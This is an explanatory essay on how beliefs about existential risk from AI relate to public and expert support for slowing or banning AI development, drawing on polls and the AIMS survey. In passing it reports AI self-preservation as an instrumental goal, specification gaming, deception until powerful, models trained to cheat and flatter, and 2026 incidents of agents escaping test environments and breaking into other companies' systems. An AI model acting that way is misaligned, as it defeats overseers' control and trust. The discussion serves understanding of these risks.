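# How beliefs about existential risk from AI relate to support for restraining its development

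## Background: the argument about uncontrolled AI and the kinds of restraint proposed

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built such a system yet, and some people want companies and governments to hold back the work that could lead to one. Restraint here means any deliberate limit on how fast or how far developers push AI capabilities. Other people oppose restraint, and some of them think the danger is imaginary. Presumably they would change sides if they came to believe in it, but that is hard to test without specifying which claim they would be accepting and which limit they would then be expected to support.

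### The argument in four premises

The argument comes in many versions, and most of them rely on the same four premises:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. That AI will pursue goals of its own.
3. Those goals will not reliably match human interests.
4. People will be unable to stop it.

Together, these claims imply a risk rather than a certainty, because humanity may survive if an AI's goals diverge from human interests only occasionally or in ways people can tolerate.

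The first premise is a forecast about technology. One basis for it is recursive self-improvement, an idea that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) traces to Irving John Good in 1965. An AI that can raise its own intelligence also gets better at raising it, so it could surpass human ability fairly quickly. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), keeps the basic worry that very powerful agents with faulty objectives might have default incentives to disempower people, but does not treat a rapid takeoff as essential to it.

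Saying that an AI has its "own goals" means that it steers towards some outcome over many steps and finds another way when something blocks it, whether or not it has feelings or malice. The difficulty comes from instrumental goals, which are worth having only because they serve some further goal. Staying in operation is the standard example. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* explains that an AI would probably prioritise this whatever its final goal, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off.

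*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes two ways in which trying to give an AI system good goals can fail. In specification gaming, the goal that the designers wrote down differs from the one they had in mind. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for every minute in which its camera sees no dirt can earn the full reward by covering the camera. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. For example, a program trained on mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner may learn to find exits or may learn to go to the top right, and nobody can tell which until it is given a maze with the exit somewhere else.

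The fourth premise is about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that act against their interests. Speakers who defend this premise mostly appeal to the gap in intelligence between AI and people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one of them, a much more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people could not control it or bargain with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers three ways of losing control: people could hand it over passively, AI systems could actively undermine it, or someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. It notes that today's systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control, but that this is evidence about component capabilities and does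 not show that any current system could bring about a full loss of control. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, are similarly partial evidence.

A sceptic can reject any one of the four premises, and it matters which. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) show this in *AI Survival Stories* with a two-premise version of the argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper sorts the ways humanity might survive, or "survival stories", by the premise that fails. The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if extremely powerful AI arrives but its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and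 disable the dangerous systems.

A ban is therefore one of the ways in which the argument's first premise could turn out false. This makes opinion harder to measure, because a person's risk estimate, the probability they give to an existential catastrophe caused by AI (often called p(doom)), depends partly on how much restraint they expect. Someone who is sure that governments will ban superintelligence in time may give a very low number and strongly support a ban. Someone else may give the same number because they think the technology will stall, and so see no point in banning anything.

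Some people who doubt the four premises still expect disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" risk, an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken political and economic structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Evidence that superintelligence is far off would reassure people worried about the decisive risk much more than those worried about the accumulative one.

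### From slower progress to a permanent ban

Proposals for restraint differ so much in strength that "for or against?" is barely a question. In rough order, from weakest to strongest:

1. Slower progress. Companies go on developing AI and take more time over it. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).
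2. Mandatory safety tests. Development continues, but outsiders must check the result. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.
3. A temporary pause. Work on the most capable systems stops for a fixed time or until some institution is ready. The best-known case is the open letter of 2023, in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to stop for at least six months, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.
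4. A ban until safety is shown. Work on superintelligence stops, and only evidence of safety can restart it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology) launched in late 2025, has this form. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban, which Hardin (2026) gives in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*: broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support.
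5. A permanent ban. No evidence lifts it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one for superintelligence in September 2026.

A pause and a ban until safety is shown can look alike at first but end differently. Six months will pass regardless, and a government can set up an agency if it wants one, but proof that superintelligence is safe might never come. The signatories do not agree on what to call the fourth form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says in Hardin's announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, someone who opposes all bans could also sign it.

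Bills can also combine forms of restraint. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. It defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a system that is only as good as people at most things. A voter could reasonably oppose banning such a system but support a ban on machines that can overthrow governments.

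A measure's strength therefore depends on both how long it lasts and how much it covers. A permanent ban on systems that do not exist yet might disturb daily life less than a six-month halt to everything. Casar relies on this point when he tells reporters, in the Scripps News story, that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

One person can therefore favour the first form and oppose the last without contradiction. Someone might find the companies careless but hope that very advanced AI will cure diseases. Slower progress would delay the cures, while a permanent ban might rule some of them out. Many Americans seem to reason along these lines. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted AI stopped completely. They expected medical and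 scientific breakthroughs from it, and most thought that the United States must develop it faster than China, yet they asked for a slowdown. These answers need to be read with caution, because a policy might not be able to both slow development and keep it faster than China's.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A person's risk belief is whether, overall, they accept or reject the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Their attitude to restraint is how far they support or oppose a given form of it. People who discuss how the two are connected often confuse three questions: whether risk belief and attitude are correlated across people, whether changing the belief changes the attitude, and what attitude a person would hold if they accepted the claim.

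A hypothetical town is debating a rule to keep dogs on a lead in the park. A pollster finds that residents who think loose dogs are dangerous mostly support the rule, while those who think them harmless mostly oppose it. Belief and attitude are clearly correlated, but much of the correlation may come from dog ownership, since owners enjoy letting their dogs run and the dog they know best is gentle. The council then sends every household the figures on dog bites. A month later, the owners rate the danger a little higher but oppose the rule just as firmly. Then a neighbour asks one of these owners what she would want if she accepted that a loose dog was going to maim a child in that park this year, and she says she would want the rule immediately.

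The answers are yes, no and yes, and nobody in the town has been inconsistent. The council's figures raised the owner's estimate slightly, whereas the neighbour asked her to imagine a much larger rise. Her reply expresses a conditional attitude, which is the attitude she would hold if she accepted a stated risk. She can have it for years without becoming convinced that the risk is real.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys can show whether the belief and the attitude are correlated, and regression studies that hold age or party constant still show only correlation. To learn whether changing the belief changes the attitude, researchers have to change the belief, ideally in an experiment with a control group. The conditional attitude, meaning whether someone would support restraint if they accepted the risk, is the hardest to measure. Researchers can ask about it directly,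 but people are not always good at predicting their own views, and their answers mean little unless the question states how large the risk is and which form of restraint is proposed. Someone who fully accepts the risk may still oppose a domestic ban because they think it would only give the lead to a less careful country.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of public opinion research on AI, points out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. The great majority of the survey questions in the database it uses are about what people think.

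### How many people oppose restraint

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times) reports that 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". According to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026), 70 percent of those under 30 chose it, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over.

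The 35 percent of Americans who gave one of the other two answers do not all oppose restraint. About 80 percent of the same respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about 20 percent did not, so at least 15 of the 35 percentage points must come from people who did, or more than four in ten of those who did not say "too fast". People who want the government to keep AI under control may not support a particular law, but they are unlikely to oppose every limit.

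However, "about right" is an opinion about speed, which is what the weakest form of restraint addresses. Someone content with today's pace may still want every new model tested before release. They may also want a ban on superintelligence, if they are content with the pace only because today's systems seem manageable. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque quoted in the Los Angeles Times story, says that she has "all the normal concerns", among them that AI will make people lazy, and that the speed "doesn't really bother" her. Her quoted remarks don't show what she thinks of mandatory tests.

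Some of the 27 percent may have no firm view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, found almost the same share worried about the pace, 63 percent. But 16 percent were not sure, and only 19 percent said that the pace was about right. A YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May found 22 percent for "about the right pace" and 1 percent for "too slowly". The party gap varies more between polls than these totals do. In the YouGov poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said "too quickly", a gap of 5 points, compared with 22 points in the AP-NORC poll. President Trump's public resistance to a slowdown may have made Republicans less likely to give that answer between the two polls, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the difference is weak evidence of change.

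The 64 percent are not necessarily supporters of restraint who fear for humanity's survival. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the same Los Angeles Times story, worries most about losing his job. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74 percent of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, while 13 percent thought it was. This does not show how many want to restrain AI's development, because rules on use, such as those for chatbots in schools, can leave the development of more capable systems untouched.

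Questions about specific measures give a closer estimate of opposition, which varies with the measure. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that, of more than 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress, 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted the pause but not the ban could not say so. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured the current unregulated development. The institute campaigns for the ban it asked about, and the word "unregulated" puts people off, so 5 percent is probably too low as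 a count of people who would refuse every form of restraint, while the 35 percent from the AP-NORC question is certainly too high.

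## Why people oppose restraint, and which reasons depend on disbelieving the risk

People who would vote against every limit on AI development may have any of five reasons, and only the first requires them to think that the danger is imaginary or remote:

1. The risk is not real, or it is too far off to act on now.
2. The risk is real, but restraint would not reduce it.
3. The risk is real, but the benefits of going ahead are worth it.
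4. Whatever the risk, the means of restraint are unacceptable, because they would give a government or a few companies too much power.
5. It would not be a loss if AI replaced humanity.

Opponents often give several of these reasons at once. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, gave four of the five in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because software is not alive and wants nothing. He also warned that China might win the race, said AI could improve almost everything people care about, and argued that safety rules would shield a cartel of large companies from competition. If he became convinced that software can pursue its own goals, he would have to stop denying the argument's second premise, but he would still have the other three reasons to oppose restraint.

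### Denying the danger

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

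One of LeCun's reasons is that large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, will not lead to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) describes a lecture in Paris in September 2026 in which he said this. He thinks such intelligence requires an internal model of the physical world, which a system can use to predict what will happen next. His argument denies the first premise, that people will build AI far more capable than themselves, but only for language models. He promotes a rival design meant to supply what language models lack, so he can hardly believe that machines will always be less capable than people.

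His other reason is that people can keep AI under control, which denies the fourth premise. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he argued against slowing development in Seoul in October. He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that developing it with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He explains the incidents of 2026 in the same way. He tells Forlini that OpenAI's agents were doing what people had asked of them when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed".

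People disbelieve the risk for different reasons, and different evidence bears on each. If someone believes that language models can't outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking, a model that did so would refute that belief. They could still believe that competent engineers would keep the model contained. That second belief would probably weaken only if an AI escaped from an environment they considered well designed.

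Other sceptics are less dismissive of existential risk, or support some restraint without being persuaded of the risk. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan tells Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction idea but not an absurd one, and that it does harm when it dominates public debate. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames companies for rewarding their models on crude measures, such as test scores and user approval, which teach the models to cheat and flatter. Yet he also thinks the race to advance AI is irresponsible and wants companies to build narrower systems for particular fields.

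### The case that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for the first reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which had major effects but took decades to spread through society. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread over decades too, and because they believe people can and should stay in charge of it.

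Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, although they consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually conceive it. They dispute the argument that growing capability leads to disaster. In their account, a capable system would first have to acquire power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and that power would then have to lead to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to give AI goals that suit its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor would block that step by limiting what a system can reach. For example, engineers can give each program access only to what its task requires, monitor it as it runs, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold.

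Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system with badly chosen goals would ever get to run anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. One objection is that a clever system could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems as detectors.

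The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, rejects this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes, among other claims, that control is enough without alignment. Whether control is enough is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's risk estimate or attitude. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the second and third premises and still expect humanity to be safe if containment works on systems that are trying to defeat it, but they lose most of their grounds for reassurance if it doesn't.

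Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually willing to say what would count against their view. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A forecaster's estimate of AI risk would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor in the same way, because they think such numbers rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

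*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 Asterisk essay by proponents of the normal-technology view and their opponents from the AI Futures Project. It contains the proponents' clearest statement of what would prove them wrong. They agree that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the decade. Strong AGI means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. The essay also repeats the proponents' earlier admission that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved".

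High test scores would not be enough to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such results are weak evidence of whether AI can do the job in question. Both sides in Asterisk expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. In a guide to their position on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their views. But they also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Someone with this kind of view might not change their mind much as the evidence builds up, and then give up the whole position at once.

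AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* revises parts of that view in response to the incidents of 2026. It says the earlier view was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to what can go wrong before a model's release. However, it argues that the incidents support the view's expectation of gradual change, because the public learned about misbehaving agents while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. It says a further test of the view is whether public anger leads companies to change their behavior.

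Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating a conditional attitude too. They oppose nonproliferation, a family of policies that limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. But they write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if one views future AI as a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems an appealing approach and "possibly even a necessary one". So their opposition depends partly on disbelieving that view. They also advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. But they argue that nonproliferation would be nearly impossible to enforce, and they could still make this argument if they changed their minds about superintelligence.

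### Accepting the danger and still opposing restraint

Someone can think that restraint would fail without denying any of the four premises. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb requires material that is hard to get, such as enriched uranium, which inspectors can monitor. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the methods are public and rivals can match the most advanced systems within months.

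They write mainly about keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, which is a different aim from ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence. A short lead matters less if everyone has stopped, but a great deal if only some developers stop, since their rivals could catch up within months and then overtake them.

Belief that AI is unusually dangerous can even strengthen opposition to restraint. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It still supports a similar policy, arguing that because AI is so abnormal, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

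How a higher estimate of existential risk affects support for restraint depends on the efficacy a person expects, meaning the share of the risk that a given form of restraint would remove. Suppose a woman expects a pause to remove a fifth of the risk. If she puts the risk at 10 percent, she expects the pause to reduce it by 2 percentage points, and if she puts it at 50 percent, by 10 points. A man who expects the pause to remove none of the risk sees no benefit at either estimate, so persuading him that the risk is higher won't increase his support. Another man expects the pause to increase the risk by a fifth, because careless developers would take the lead. If his estimate rises from 10 to 50 percent, the harm he expects from the pause rises from 2 points to 10, and he will oppose it more firmly.

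The third reason, that the benefits are worth the risk, is also compatible with all four premises. Andreessen gives an extreme version of its central claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he writes that slowing AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He does not believe in the existential risk, but someone who does could still agree that delay kills people.

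Whether accepting the risk would change the minds of people who oppose restraint because they want AI's benefits depends on how large they think the risk is. People who accept that superintelligence *could* destroy humanity may put the chance at one in a hundred and think that better medicine justifies it. If they came to believe that it almost certainly *would*, they would see very little benefit to weigh against the risk, because nobody would be left to use a cure for cancer. Each person must have some level of risk between these two at which they would start to support restraint, and that level will be higher for people who expect more from AI or need its cures sooner.

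### Objections to the means

In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI's slow effects on jobs but thinks its dangers are unusual enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it has three features: it acts on harms that have not happened yet, it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They ask for stronger justification with each feature.

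They also point to earlier technologies, such as encryption. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. They fear that restraining AI would require the state to take ever wider powers over what people may build and publish, and that it would keep those powers when the next technology came along. They acknowledge, however, that people accepted more government surveillance after terrorists started using dynamite.

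This objection denies no premise, but it is really three objections, and accepting the risk affects each of them differently.

Kapoor and Narayanan demand stronger justification, but they do not say that governments should never act on anticipated harms, so strong enough evidence of an approaching catastrophe could meet their standard. Thompson shares much of their view of the economy but favours intervention, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about the danger itself.

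A second objection concerns legitimacy. In the earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone could still think that the government has no right to act until it can convince the rest of the public. However, this position becomes hard to defend if the danger is close, because the people who reject the belief would die along with everyone else.

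The third objection, a fear of concentrated power, depends least on disbelieving the risk. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an authority that can inspect every large data centre, and that authority could become a permanent tyranny. This would itself be an existential catastrophe, so people with this fear would have to weigh two existential risks. An opponent who became convinced of the risk from AI might look for a form of restraint that needs less power to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor already support some such measures. In Asterisk, they and their opponents agree that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced systems and that whistleblowers need stronger protection.

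### Welcoming a successor

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (a way of training AI through rewards), thinks that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity or could decide its course. He said that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He suggested that people could think of these systems as their offspring and take pride in them.

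Sutton therefore grants most of what the argument for existential risk needs. He rejects an assumption outside the four premises, that it would be bad for humanity to lose its place. Better evidence that AI will take over would only confirm what he expects, but evidence about what the successor would be like might change his mind. A person can be happy to hand the future over to wise and contented machines but horrified at leaving it to one that feels nothing and cares only about making paperclips. Someone who welcomes humanity dwindling peacefully over centuries may also want strict limits on AI to prevent a sudden extinction. Even then, Sutton could fall back on his first step and argue that restraint can't be enforced because nobody can decide humanity's course.

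### Scientists and builders who accept the risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, who went on to act very differently from one another, included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

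Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades without much fear of them. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. After ChatGPT came out, Bengio shortened his forecast from decades or centuries to years or decades. Much of the change in both men's views came from accepting the first premise, that very capable AI might arrive soon. Both later signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

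Bengio had already signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but Hinton had not. Hinton said at the time that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. So for a while he believed in the risk but rejected a pause for the second of the five reasons. His signature on the 2025 statement does not show that he changed his mind about this, because that statement asks for a ban until safety is shown rather than a six-month pause.

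The example of two eminent scientists does not show what most people would do. They are famous in this debate partly because they changed their minds, and the news would not have covered a professor who read the same papers and carried on as before.

AI developers claim that their own restraint would achieve little. Elon Musk compared AI to a summoned demon in 2014. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and founded the AI company xAI. That July he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that it did not seem realistic. Anthropic justifies its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradually releasing more capable systems gives society time to adapt. All three companies also promise great benefits, so their leaders rely on the third reason as well as the second.

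The argument "If we stop, others will carry on" gives a company a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that stops everyone. An executive who believes it could build as fast as possible while lobbying for a worldwide pause, so continuing to build is poor evidence that a person opposes restraint. The Korea Times notes that by the autumn of 2026, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all joined calls to "pace" the most advanced work. This would mean something close to slower progress, the weakest form of restraint.

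Critics suspect that calls for restraint are partly self-interested. A controlled slowdown would suit the leading companies financially, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*. It would partly preserve their lead and let them sell ordinary products instead of paying for expensive research that may not earn anything before they go public. LeCun, in the lecture that Alliancy describes, says that those who sound the alarm do it partly to present themselves as ethical. Andreessen made a similar accusation in 2023, when he compared some supporters of AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere Baptists campaigned for it.

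These charges do not show that the executives disbelieve in the risk. If they did show this, the executives' conduct would be no evidence of how belief affects people. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. LeCun tells Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies made up the danger to sell AI. Talking Points Memo does not dismiss the safety concerns, and suspects that several explanations are true at once.

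Self-interest more plausibly affects which conclusion a sincere believer in the risk finds convincing. The head of an AI company has a strong incentive to decide that careful people like himself should build the dangerous technology, and to prefer a slowdown that keeps the company in business to a ban that might close it. Self-interest may also influence opponents of restraint, since Andreessen invests in AI companies and LeCun has founded one. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he began to warn the public, and Bengio works mainly in universities and non-profit research. Both had less to lose from a ban than Altman or Amodei, which may be one reason they called for much more restraint despite holding the same belief.

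## How closely risk beliefs and support for restraint go together in surveys

To learn how risk beliefs relate to attitudes to restraint beyond a few famous scientists and executives, researchers have to ask a large group of people about both and compare each person's answers. Most polls report the two results separately, so if half of the public fears AI and half wants to slow it down, those could be the same people or entirely different ones.

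### Perceived risk and support for limits on AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares risk beliefs with support for restraint among 1,099 American adults. Its data come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, conducted between May and July 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The sample roughly matched the census on age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and region. Respondents rated most statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

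Four statements measured perceived risk. One was that AI "is likely to cause human extinction", and the others were that AI may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations. Three statements measured support for slowing AI down: that the respondent supports public campaigns to slow it, supports government regulation that slows it, and opposes such regulation (scored in reverse). Three more measured support for bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentience in AI. Bullock and colleagues averaged each set of answers into a single score. On average, respondents were slightly worried and slightly in favour of restraint, scoring 4.56 for perceived risk, 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans, where 4 is neutral.

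Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans. A correlation of 0 means that two things have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that about seven in ten people who perceive above-average risk also support slowing AI more than average.

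Some of this could come from other differences between people. Women and older people, for example, were more supportive of both kinds of restraint. Bullock and colleagues therefore used regression, which estimates how closely each factor goes with support when the others stay the same. Age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI together explained 6 to 8 percent of the variance in support, a measure of how much respondents differ. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI technology raised this to between 20 and 28 percent. Then adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent for both slowing AI and bans.

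Those steps measure only the variance that perceived risk explains beyond trust and background. On its own, perceived risk would explain 36 percent of the variance in support for slowing and 41 percent for bans (the squares of the two correlations). Some of this overlaps with what trust explains, because people who trust AI also tend to see less risk in it. Conservatives were a little more supportive of bans than liberals, but among people with the same level of trust and perceived risk, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

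After all these controls, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more support for bans. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Here it was 1.62 points for perceived risk, 1.56 for slowing and 1.63 for bans. Suppose two respondents are alike in age, politics, trust and everything else in the regression, but one perceives two standard deviations more risk, scoring about 6 rather than 3 on the seven-point scale. That respondent's expected support is then higher by 2 × 0.49 × 1.56, or about 1.5 points, for slowing AI and by about 1.9 points for bans.

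The same figures can be turned into expected levels of support, if the relation is a straight line and everyone is average in other respects:

| Perceived risk (1 to 7) | Expected support for slowing AI | Expected support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (lowest possible) | 3.11 | 2.60 |
| 2.94 (one standard deviation below average) | 4.03 | 3.75 |
| 4.56 (average) | 4.79 | 4.71 |
| 6.18 (one standard deviation above average) | 5.55 | 5.67 |

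People who see less risk than most are therefore not usually opponents of restraint. Someone whose perceived risk is one standard deviation below average is expected to be neutral about slowing AI. Even someone who strongly disagrees with all four risk statements is expected to oppose slowing AI only mildly, and bans somewhat more. Something besides low perceived risk must contribute to firm opposition, and the regression leaves 54 percent of the variance unexplained. Trust in government is one other factor, and it goes with slightly more support for restraint at any level of perceived risk.

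### How far the AIMS result can be trusted

This survey's measure of perceived risk covers much more than existential risk. It averages answers to four statements, only one of which is about extinction. Someone who is sure that AI will harm her, her country and future generations by taking jobs and spreading lies, but who dismisses the idea of extinction, would answer 7, 7, 7 and 1. Her score of 5.5 would be well above the average. Respondents agreed least with the extinction statement, which averaged 3.86, compared with 5.07 for the statement about harm to future generations.

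Bullock and colleagues give correlations only for the combined score, so their results do not show whether fear of extinction goes with support for restraint more or less closely than fear of ordinary harm does. Fear of extinction is probably related to that support to some degree, because answers to the four statements mostly rose and fell together (Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 out of a possible 1). The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the correlation for extinction alone.

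The score for bans has a similar problem. Two of its three statements are about AI smarter than humans, but the third and most popular is about sentient AI, which someone could want to ban out of concern for the AI itself. Support for that ban may also be fragile. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, found that only 31 percent of the public agreed with government bans on AI that has subjective experience, while 41 percent disagreed.

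Another difficulty is that the risk and support scores come from the same questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and almost all of these statements were worded so that agreeing meant more risk or more support. The two opposite statements about regulation provide a rough check. If everyone had answered them consistently, their averages would have added up to 8. They added up to 8.30 (4.90 and 3.40), so the tendency to agree seems to have been small on average.

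A general dislike of AI could also produce all of these answers. People who find the technology creepy may agree that it is dangerous and that someone should slow it down, without having reasoned from one to the other. Bullock and colleagues tested for a single factor behind all the main answers. It accounted for 37 percent of the variance, below the 50 percent that researchers usually treat as a warning sign. They describe the test as suggestive, not definitive, and say that their data can't show what causes what.

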